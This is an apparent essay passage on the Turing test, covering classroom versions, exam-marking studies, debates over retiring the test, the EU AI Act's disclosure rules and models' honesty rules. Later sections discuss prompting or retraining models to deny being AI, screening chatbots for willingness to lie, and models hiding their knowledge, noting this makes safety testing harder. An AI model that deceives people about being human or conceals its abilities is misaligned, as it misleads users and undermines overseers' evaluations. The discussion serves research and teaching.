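The Cringe Test, which Geoghegan (2026) describes in *GIFT-AI*, is the current exercise closest to a three-party test. He ran it with about 50 master's students in communication at the University of Gothenburg. Students work in groups of three to six. One or more ask questions, another answers from outside the room, and a mediator puts each question to both that student and ChatGPT-4o. The mediator copies the two answers into a plain document so that the formatting doesn't reveal which is which. Geoghegan recommends at least ten minutes of questions before anyone reveals which answers came from ChatGPT.

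He varied the model's persona between groups without telling them. The model played a neutral young adult, a friendly one, an apathetic one, or a devious human pretending to be an AI. His aim was to have students examine everyday language closely and notice how judgments about intelligence depend on culture, class and education, not to find out whether the machine would pass.

Students usually spotted the machine quickly. Its answers were often too long or too exact. When one group asked about the weather in Colombia, the hidden student gave a single temperature, while the machine, using its neutral persona, reported on three cities and the Caribbean coast. The machine's attempts at slang, such as "probs", struck students as "cringe", which gave the exercise its name. The machine fooled students only when the human witness deliberately imitated an AI.

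These are Geoghegan's own observations, with no count of right and wrong verdicts, so they can't be compared directly with a win rate. With a persona prompt, the same model had fooled undergraduates in San Diego in most two-party games. In Gothenburg, many of the judges knew who the hidden student was and how that person wrote. Geoghegan also chose the personas for class discussion rather than to win. The exercise was the most popular in the course, and the discussion gradually moved from whether machines can think to how this one had been prompted.

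*Turing's Test*, an exercise in an introductory AI course at Willamette University, has students in groups of three play three 20-minute games, so that everyone takes each role once. They pass messages through a shared Google document, and one student relays them to and from Gemini. The judge may not ask questions about the class or the campus, such as what the school mascot is. Students can write their own prompt and must record the one they use. The teacher's sample prompt explains the game to the model but gives it no persona, and it comes with a warning that it isn't very good. Afterwards, each student writes very short answers to questions such as whether Gemini is more intelligent than a cat, an ecosystem or an assistant professor of computer science. Two of the other questions are more useful because they ask how much the result depended on the prompt and on the design of the experiment.

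Aarhus University's *The Turing Test* is a quiz that teachers can adapt to almost any subject. Before class, students answer a few questions about the course without using a chatbot or seeing one another's answers. The teacher then shows some of these answers, mixed with a chatbot's, and the class votes on each one. Voting takes about 30 minutes, followed by 20 minutes of group discussion and 15 minutes of discussion with the whole class. Students are meant to learn what chatbots can do, practise judging sources and discuss the proper use of chatbots in their own studies. The quiz works with a large class, but students can't ask follow-up questions before voting, so it tests only whether a piece of text looks human.

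Marino, in *ChatGPT Is Not Your Friend*, describes a similar activity for teaching writing. Each student writes a four-sentence answer to a question, gets another from ChatGPT and posts one of the two for classmates to judge. Even the first class found this difficult. Some students had told the model to write like a school pupil or to make mistakes. Others had learned to imitate ChatGPT by writing complete sentences of similar length and structure. Marino concluded that the activity tested the students' skill at writing in other voices more than it tested the AI. He would gladly count that skill among the course's goals.

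Human witnesses can spoil a classroom Turing test as easily as a weak prompt can. If students pose as machines because it is more fun, a high score for the machine is little evidence that it can pass as human.

*Testing the Turing Test with ChatGPT* describes an essay question that Walmsley set in 2023 and 2024 for a philosophy course at University College Cork, usually taken by about 40 undergraduates. Students who chose the question played the imitation game with ChatGPT, then used Turing's 1950 article to argue whether it had passed. They also discussed which topics would make it more likely to pass and what the result implied about the test. Their 2,500-word essays covered humour, slang, morality, sport and perfumery, and Walmsley soon required screenshots of the conversations. Students were enthusiastic. The task is weak as an experiment because a student who chats with ChatGPT alone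 already knows which player is the machine. It works better as a philosophy exercise because students have to connect what they saw to an argument they have read.

### From weeks of programming to a paragraph

The teams in New Mexico worked for weeks on bots that mostly recombined other people's sentences. Today, a student can use a model that a company runs online and write a paragraph describing the person it should play. Jones and Bergen did little more to prepare the models in the experiments that GPT-4.5 passed. The student may not even have to write the paragraph, since GPT-5.2 wrote its own for the Finnish test.

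Some beginners' courses already have students build chatbots, though the two assignments below don't require the bot to pass as human. In Madar's *LLM Chatbot*, students who know basic Python build a chatbot around a language model in about two to three hours. The model keeps no memory between messages, so the students write code that sends it the earlier conversation each time. Writing Commons' *Build a Custom Chatbot* has students in a writing course make a bot on a website that requires no coding.

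Purdue University's *Homework 1* (2026) is a modern counterpart to Trump-Bot. Teams build one chatbot that imitates Joe Biden and another that imitates Donald Trump, then have them debate aloud in class for ten minutes. The teacher provides access to OpenAI's models but warns that a good imitation will probably require at least fine-tuning. The audience knows that both speakers are machines, so this isn't a Turing test either.

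In *Implementing the Turing Test with Large Language Models for AI Education*, a bachelor's project at Bauhaus-Universität Weimar, Al Jasim (2025) built a full online game where players look for the bot. The bots were GPT-4 and LLaMA, prompted to have different personalities. Twelve people tried the first version in 2024 and identified the bots very easily. The bots replied to every message, wrote long answers too fast and lacked information about current events. Some also followed messages designed to override their instructions.

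Al Jasim then added delays, assuming that people read 240 words a minute and type 40, so a 20-word reply would take about 30 seconds to type. Players still caught the bots in three of four games. One complained that a bot had replied faster than anyone could read, think and write. Four games are too few to show whether the changes helped, but the project illustrates how much work a student still has to do after choosing a model. Jones and Bergen had needed similar adjustments.

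The exercise is now less useful for teaching programming because it has become so easy. Tapia's students had to build a store of knowledge before their bots could answer anything. A student who only writes a persona prompt learns a good deal about judges and evidence but little about programming, so the exercise now suits courses in research methods, writing or AI literacy better than programming courses. An advanced programming class could still make it demanding by having students fine-tune a downloadable model and measure whether it beats the same model with a good prompt.

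### Coursework that passes as a student's own

Paul Fyfe told his students at North Carolina State University to "cheat" on their final paper by mixing their own writing with AI text so that he couldn't tell which was which (*Term Paper Turing Test*, 2023). They then wrote about the experience without AI. Every student expected cheating this way to be easy but eventually reported the opposite, because they still had to find ideas and select, arrange and revise the text.

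Students who hand in AI text without permission may have a much easier task than passing a Turing test. Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues (2024), in *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*, submitted 63 unedited GPT-4 answers to online psychology exams at the University of Reading. The markers, who didn't know about the study, missed 94% of them and gave them grades averaging half a grade boundary higher than real students'. Unlike judges in a Turing test, the markers had no special reason to suspect a machine and couldn't question the writer. In a study reported by FE Week, a British education newspaper, 43 markers did look for AI while grading almost 1,000 scripts. They wrongly flagged some students' work, because weaker students also write superficial answers that stray from the question. More realistic tasks may not help. The Cheat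 Sheet's *Human Graders Do Not Spot AI, Authentic Assessments Are No Shield* describes a study in which ChatGPT got good grades on such tasks and graders didn't notice. Markers do catch some cases. In *Generative AI tools in reflective essays*, teaching assistants noticed essays that seemed to have two authors, one of them far more polished than a first-year student. Detection software flagged about a fifth of that class, though with a warning to treat its results cautiously. Cameron Jones, in Tech & Learning's *GPT-4.5 Has Passed The Turing Test. What Does That Mean For Teachers?*, suggests that teachers who can't tell a student's work from a model's should ask what the assessment is for.

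### A class exercise that would work

A teacher could combine the best parts of these exercises in one session of about 85 minutes. The version below is for 30 students and compares two prompts, because the prompt made a large difference in earlier tests.

1. Before class, the teacher chooses a model, writes a bare prompt and a persona prompt, tries both and doesn't change them afterwards.
2. The teacher explains that the class will save the conversations, asks for consent and offers another task to anyone who declines. Students think of questions in advance. They may not ask for personal details or about things that only classmates would know.
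3. Students form ten groups of three, preferably with people they don't know well. Each group has a judge, a human witness and a mediator, with the judge in a separate room.
4. The mediator draws a slip saying which prompt to use and tosses a coin to decide whether the human is witness A or B. Of the 30 slips, 15 are for each prompt.
5. The judge types a question in a shared document. The mediator gets both answers and pastes them in together after exactly one minute, as plain text and without corrections. In 12 minutes, the judge can ask about eight questions.
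6. The human witness tries to help the judge and may not imitate an AI. If the judge is right, both get a small reward.
7. The judge picks the human, gives a confidence rating and writes down the main reason. Nobody reveals the answer yet.
8. The students swap roles and play twice more, so that everyone has judged once. The class then adds up the results for each prompt and checks which reasons went with correct verdicts.

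Setup takes ten minutes, the three rounds take 15 minutes each including swaps, and the discussion takes half an hour, for a total of 85 minutes.

The class would have 30 games, 15 with each prompt. If the persona raised the machine's win rate from 36% to 73%, as it did for GPT-4.5, the class would have only about an even chance of finding a statistically significant difference. It would be much less likely to detect the smaller effect the persona had on LLaMa. Students would still see how much the machine's manner depends on a few lines of text, and they could find out whether slang or spelling mistakes had misled them.

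The exercise would involve too few games to show that a model passes. If the machine won 8 of 15 games with the persona, its true win rate could plausibly be from about 27% to 79%. Ruling out a five-point advantage for the judges would take more than 600 games. Judges in later rounds would also have an advantage if they had already seen the machine's answers as mediators, so the class should analyze the first round separately. Teachers could pool results from several years if they kept the same prompts and downloadable model.

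### What would make it routine

Teachers no longer need to write software to run a Turing test. A shared document is enough for one class, and ready-made systems also exist. *The Turing Game* (Lewandowski, Schmid and colleagues, 2025) presents one that connects two human players and a chatbot over the internet. The humans try to identify each other while the chatbot tries to pass as human. A teacher using such a system would avoid most of the copying and the problems with timing.

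Curriculum guidelines give teachers a reason to mention the test but not to run it. "The Turing test and its flaws" is a core topic in *AI-Introduction*, a unit of CS2023, the current guidelines for computer science degrees from the professional society ACM and two partner organisations. The suggested outcome is that students can describe the test and the Chinese Room, John Searle's argument that a program could give the right answers without understanding them. Torrey and colleagues noted that students were also expected only to describe the test under the 2013 edition. The unit, which also covers the basic types of AI system, has two core hours, so an 85-minute test would take up most of that time.

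AI literacy, a general understanding of what AI can and can't do, is a more promising route. Segersven and Henttonen argue in *Cultural Competence in Context* that the outcome of a Turing test depends partly on how well participants understand AI. A test can therefore reveal a society's misconceptions about AI at a given time, which gives teachers a reason to repeat the exercise as models change. But literacy lessons can be short. Under New York City's new policy, high school students will have two 45-minute lessons a year, according to ConsumerAffairs' *New York City is putting the brakes on AI*. The Aarhus quiz would have to be 20 minutes shorter to fit into one of them.

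The same policy makes live tests harder to run in schools. For the 2026–27 school year, New York has banned generative AI tools for students up to eighth grade, nearly 600,000 children and about two-thirds of its enrolment. In high schools, up to 50,000 students can use one of five approved programs under a trained teacher's supervision. Los Angeles went further and stopped students of all ages from using generative AI on the district's devices. *LAUSD adopts moratorium on student AI use* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reported that senior officials did this on their own authority and that some school board members learned of it only at a meeting in September.

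Teachers could probably still give a Turing test quiz where students are banned from using AI. Teachers in New York City are still allowed to use AI to plan lessons, according to The Korea Times' *AI banned for elementary, middle school students in NYC* (2026). A teacher could generate the machine's answers at home and print them out, so that no student would use a chatbot.

The limits may not last, either. Both districts blocked ChatGPT soon after its release, as Mills Rodrigo (2026) recalls in *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*. By May 2023 New York's schools chancellor was ready to embrace it, and by August Los Angeles was considering looser rules. But Klein (2026), in *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?*, describes the current restrictions as part of a wider movement against AI and screens in schools. The restrictions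 don't apply to universities, where most of the recent exercises took place.

Consent is a smaller obstacle. Geoghegan's university didn't require formal releases for a class exercise, but he asked his students' permission before publishing what they had said. A teacher who only wants a discussion can delete the conversations afterwards, but one who wants to publish results or pool them over several years will need clearer permission and should also check what the model's provider does with students' messages.

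Boredom may be harder to overcome. Torrey and colleagues warned against preparing students too well, because a test in which judges are almost always right isn't very interesting. A test in which everyone is guessing could become just as dull once the result no longer surprises anyone. Students who grew up with chatbots may not care that one can pass for a person over eight questions. The exercise could still survive as a lesson in measurement even if nobody is curious about the result, as coin tossing has in statistics classes. But Walmsley had to retest his essay question every year because ChatGPT kept changing, and some teachers won't do that work.

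### Has anyone counted the courses?

Nobody appears to have counted how many courses include a Turing test. Teachers who publish an exercise are probably more enthusiastic than most, so their reports can't show how common such exercises are. Surveys of AI teachers have covered broad areas such as philosophy, so their results don't show whether anyone ran a test.

Without a first count, nobody can tell whether Turing test exercises are becoming more common in courses. A count would be feasible, since researchers have already searched thousands of computer science syllabi for AI ethics. The count would need separate figures for courses where students read about the test, run one, or build a machine for one. If a random sample of 100 introductory AI courses included none where students run a test or build a machine for one, the true share of such courses would very probably be below 3%. A forecaster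 could call the exercise routine once that share reached, say, a quarter.

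## Will anyone still run the test in 2076?

The Turing test could disappear before any machine passes the long expert test. Researchers may decide that they can't learn anything they want to know from it, and laws or developers' own rules may keep the strongest models from posing as people. Someone will probably still run it in 2076, but more to study people and deception than to learn whether machines can think.

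### The case for retirement

On 2 October 2025 the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, held a meeting to mark the 75th anniversary of Turing's article. The Royal Society's *Celebrating the 75th anniversary of the Turing Test* (2025) lists a panel on what the Turing test of the future should be. Communications of the ACM reported that those present agreed to retire the test as an unhelpful distraction. In *Was the Turing Test always meaningless?*, the science writer Philip Ball called the speakers' verdict fairly unanimous. The attendees were not a representative sample of AI researchers, but their reasons deserve an answer.

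Their main reason was that people are too easy to fool. Wendy Hall, the computer scientist who opened the meeting, said Turing had overestimated human intelligence. Alan Kay, a pioneer of personal computing, recalled how shocked Joseph Weizenbaum was when very short exposure to his simple program ELIZA deluded normal people. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that today's chatbots fool people in the same way. He thinks society is betting enormous sums on artificial general intelligence (AGI) partly because language models arguably pass the test.

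This is a good argument against trusting users' impressions of a chatbot, but a weaker one against a controlled experiment. Weizenbaum's users had no hidden person to compare ELIZA with. When judges in San Diego compared it with a hidden person in five-minute games, they picked ELIZA as the human only 23% of the time.

Turing also knew about the tendency. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025) quotes a 1948 report in which Turing wrote that whether we see intelligence in something depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the thing itself. Someone who can explain and predict a machine's behaviour is less tempted to call it intelligent. Gonçalves thinks this is one reason Turing wanted average judges, since experts might err in the other direction.

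Passing a fair test might still prove little. Sarah Dillon, a professor at Cambridge, told the London meeting that it would show only that a machine can imitate some of a person's intellectual operations. That seems right. Her claim that the test is irrelevant because language models merely predict sequences is less convincing, since Turing designed the game to judge a machine by its conversation, not its mechanism. Gonçalves asks who, before these models, would have claimed that learning and using language requires no intelligence. He considers it a scientific discovery that a machine can master language from patterns of use, without handwritten rules.

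Indifference may threaten the test more than criticism does. GPT-4.5's success in 2025 "barely made the news", according to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*. But the test never depended much on AI laboratories. Gonçalves notes that John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, two founders of the field, treated it as a definition of their problem and never planned to run it. In 1995 Minsky publicly urged Hugh Loebner to revoke his "stupid prize". Although the test has lost prestige as a milestone, researchers have used it more, and most of the careful experiments have come since 2023.

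### What the critics would measure instead

In August 2026 the journal *Science* published "The next Turing tests", an article by José Hernández-Orallo and six colleagues. CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), a summary from the Cambridge research centre of one of the seven, explains that they want to stop asking whether a machine can imitate, match or replace a person. They propose three standpoints:

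- Diversity asks whether a system has the right mix of strengths and weaknesses for a particular role. It replaces the idea of a single ladder that leads up to human level and beyond.
- Partnership asks whether working with the system makes people more capable over time, or leaves them dependent and less skilled.
- Systemicity asks whether using it is good for society as a whole, including people other than the user.

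A chatbot that tutors children could give excellent explanations while the children stop working things out for themselves, and a five-minute conversation with it would not reveal either fact.

The article shares its name with a Cambridge conference, announced in King's E-Lab's *The Next Turing Tests* (2025) and held in the same month as the London meeting. Villegas Moreno, Calcagno and Broestl, in *From Imitation to Insight*, report that participants considered the test "not dead" but a limiting metaphor. They wanted a portfolio of measures. Some would use response times and error patterns to examine how a system reaches an answer. Others would assess how efficiently it learns in an unfamiliar environment, whether it can work out causes, how it affects people's well-being and how much energy it uses.

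Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and teacher of AI, would keep more of Turing's design. He proposed the Turing-AGI Test in The Batch's *New Year Special! Hopes for 2026* (2026). The candidate, either a machine or a skilled professional, gets a computer with internet access and ordinary software. A judge designs several days of work for it. For example, the judge might train the candidate as a call-centre operator, then have it take calls, with feedback from the judge. The machine passes if it does the work as well as a skilled person.

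Ng argues that the original Turing test rewards the wrong skill, because simulated typing errors helped to fool judges in Loebner's contests. But he values the judge's freedom to ask anything. Developers tune their models, at least indirectly, to benchmarks with published questions, and they can't do that if the judge invents the task. He would welcome a contest that every machine failed, because it would deflate exaggerated claims about AGI.

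The proposal doesn't specify how many judges and jobs a machine must face or how closely it must match the professional's performance. It would also be expensive. If each trial took three working days, 100 trials with human professionals would take 300 days of skilled work, while 100 five-minute games take a little over eight hours. None of these replacements tests whether people can tell a machine from a person, which was Turing's narrower question, so the Turing test would still have a use even if they replaced it as a measure of progress.

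### The case for keeping it

Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2026), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, expect the test to remain central to assessing machine intelligence for years. They reject calls to abandon it, arguing that almost nobody has followed Turing's instructions. Their evidence is the experiment in which GPT-4-Turbo failed, fooling only one of 37 judges. In the man-woman game used as the benchmark, the men succeeded in 21 of 37 games (57%), but with so few games that is not reliably different from guessing.

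The experiment is better evidence for adopting a stricter procedure than for judging current models. GPT-4-Turbo dates from 2023 and was prompted to answer in formal language, whereas the personas that have fooled judges elsewhere used slang. Temtsin and colleagues suggest that other language models may also fail, but GPT-5 and LLaMa had already passed a 15-minute test.

Whether a system counts as AGI matters in contracts such as the one between Microsoft and OpenAI. Some people think the Turing test could help settle this, but that seems doubtful. LLaMa with a persona prompt can pass a short test, and few people would accept this as proof that it can do any intellectual task a person can.

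Jones and Bergen defend the test on different grounds. In UC San Diego's account of their results, Bergen says the test increasingly measures human-likeness. The models won by making mistakes as a person would, and he doubts that Turing had this kind of intelligence in mind. Jones calls the test "a game about lying for the models". On this view, the test is worth running to measure how easily people are fooled, even though the London speakers gave that ease as a reason to drop it. Bergen points out that plenty of people would like to use bots to obtain social security numbers, win votes or sell products.

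Temtsin and colleagues agree that the test could serve as a warning that a chatbot can take advantage of people, and note that no mature method exists for measuring how well chatbots deceive. The Turing test would be an imperfect measure because it covers only one lie, about being human, and the judge expects that lie. A model that fails the test could still deceive many people.

Sociologists may have the most lasting reason to run the test. For two decades they have used the imitation game, usually without machines, to study whether an outsider can pass as a member of a group. *Cultural Competence in Context* explains that the outsider is caught when members are better at using the signs that distinguish the group. By replacing the outsider with a language model, researchers can study what the model has learned about the group and what the group's members believe about machines.

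A pass therefore doesn't settle the question permanently. A model that passes as a Finn may fail as a rock climber, and the way both groups talk will change with each generation. Researchers could repeat the Finnish experiment in 2076, using software that is already public, and learn from comparing the results even if every model had passed for decades. Teachers may also keep using the game to teach measurement.

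### Disclosure laws

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that people must be told at the start of the first interaction, and that the exception for obvious cases is narrow. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. A law passed in July postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and later, but Mondaq's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) confirms that the new law left this disclosure duty in place.

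A provider is anyone who develops a system, or has it developed, and offers it under their own name. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) counts as providers both organisations that build a chatbot for their own use and companies outside the EU whose systems people use in the EU. A university that builds software for a Turing test could therefore be a provider. The Finnish test took place in May 2026, before the duty applied, and its prompt told the model to say it was human if asked.

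The law probably doesn't forbid such experiments. In a three-party test, the organisers tell every judge that one of the two witnesses is a machine, but not which one. That may or may not satisfy a regulator. A two-party test is harder to defend, because the judge knows only that the witness may be a machine. An experiment that hides even this possibility, as the researchers did when they asked friends to recognise one another, would be the hardest to defend. The duty also covers only direct exchanges, so it may not apply to a class in which a student copies the machine's answers to the judge.

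The Act excludes AI systems that people develop and put into service solely for scientific research. However, Mondaq's *Article 50 EU AI Act*, which describes the Commission's draft guidelines, explains that disclosure rules still apply if anyone uses the system or its output outside research. A laboratory test with volunteers is therefore more likely to qualify for the exclusion than a public online game. The exclusion is less certain to cover a commercial model, because its developer built it for general use.

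Another part of Article 50 requires providers to mark generated text so that software can detect it. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply. A human judge wouldn't notice the mark, but organizers who let judges use software would have to remove the mark or accept that the result depends on it.

California's laws are narrower. Senate Bill 1001, passed in 2018, forbids passing off a bot as human to sell Californians something or influence their vote. Senate Bill 243, passed in 2025, requires operators of companion chatbots to tell users that the chatbot isn't human if a reasonable person would be misled. Neither law is aimed at volunteers who have agreed to act as judges.

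### A model that cannot pass and one that will not play

Developers can keep a model out of the test even where the law allows it. Meta's acceptable use policy for Llama 3.1 forbids users to present its output as human-generated, but this doesn't change what the model does. Training can restrict the model itself. Under Anthropic's published principles, its Claude models should never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks.

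The word "sincerely" is ambiguous here. A judge who types "Are you a bot?" really wants to know, but has also agreed to play a game in which witnesses may lie. A model could treat the question as part of the game and lie, or treat it as sincere and tell the truth.

Temtsin and colleagues faced this problem when they chose their machine. They asked several chatbots, already instructed to imitate a person, two questions: "Are you a bot?" and "Are you a man or a woman?" They rejected any chatbot that answered yes to the first or avoided the second. This was sensible, because they would have learned little about a chatbot's ability to imitate people from games in which it gave such answers. But experiments that screen chatbots this way test the models that will lie, which may not be the most capable ones.

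A win rate doesn't show whether a model lost because it admitted to being an AI or because it imitated a person badly. Suppose a model admits to being an AI in 30% of its games and is indistinguishable from a person in the rest. It would win half of the remaining 70%, or 35% of all its games. GPT-4.5 with the bare prompt had almost the same score, apparently because it hadn't been told what kind of person to play. Experimenters should therefore report how often a model admits to being an AI.

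Leaving those games out doesn't solve the problem, because the admissions probably come when the judge asks directly, and the remaining judges may question the model less closely. In a long expert test, almost every judge would ask. A fairer comparison would use a version of the same model trained without the rule.

Honesty rules have not yet been much of an obstacle, because models have posed as people when prompted to adopt a human persona. But some forecasters expect honesty training to delay models from passing the test, and developers could make that training much harder to override.

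A research exemption would make a test legal, but it wouldn't oblige a company to supply a model that will pose as human. Researchers can instead take an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, and retrain it to stay in character. Releasing a model this way doesn't exempt its provider from Article 50, according to Mondaq, but copies that people have already downloaded will keep working whatever the law requires.

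An open-weight model that passed the test would show that machines can pass it, even if stronger models refused to take part. If all the open-weight models failed, nobody would know whether the stronger ones could have passed.

### Pretending not to know

To pass the test, even a model that will pose as a human has to hide much of its knowledge. The prompt for GPT-4 in the 2024 test described someone "not very knowledgeable about stuff" and bad at maths. In the prompt that GPT-5.2 wrote, the model's stated aim was not to seem intelligent.

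Gonçalves objects to any special preparation for the game, and quotes a 1951 lecture in which Turing said it would be "a gross form of cheating" to arrange a machine's education so that it automatically grew into an intended form. Models learn human errors from human writing, which fits Turing's idea, but instructing a model to make mistakes through a persona prompt looks more like coaching. Gonçalves still accepts that language models now enable machines to pass.

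Imitating human ignorance also takes more than giving wrong answers at random. Suppose a judge asks ten easy questions, which a typical person gets right 95% of the time, and ten hard ones, which the same person gets right 5% of the time. The person gets about ten right in total. A machine that can answer every question could match this total by getting half of them wrong at random, but it would then miss about five of the easy ones. A typical person would miss five or more easy questions only about once in 16,000 tests. The machine has to predict which things people know and which gaps occur together in one person.

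As models learn more, they will have to hide more to pass as human, and a pass will reveal less about their other abilities. Developers also have little reason to make models better at hiding what they know. Customers rarely want an assistant that pretends not to know something, and a model that conceals its abilities is harder to test for safety. Ng's test doesn't require a machine to hide its abilities, because one that does the job better than a professional still passes.

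Organisers could keep Turing's game but change the human witness. The machine would have to hide less of its knowledge of one subject if the witness were a specialist, and of almost any subject if the witness had an AI assistant. By 2076, many people may be used to answering questions with an assistant. The judge would then have to look for personality and experience instead of gaps in knowledge, and the organisers would have to decide how much of the witness's answer could come from the assistant.
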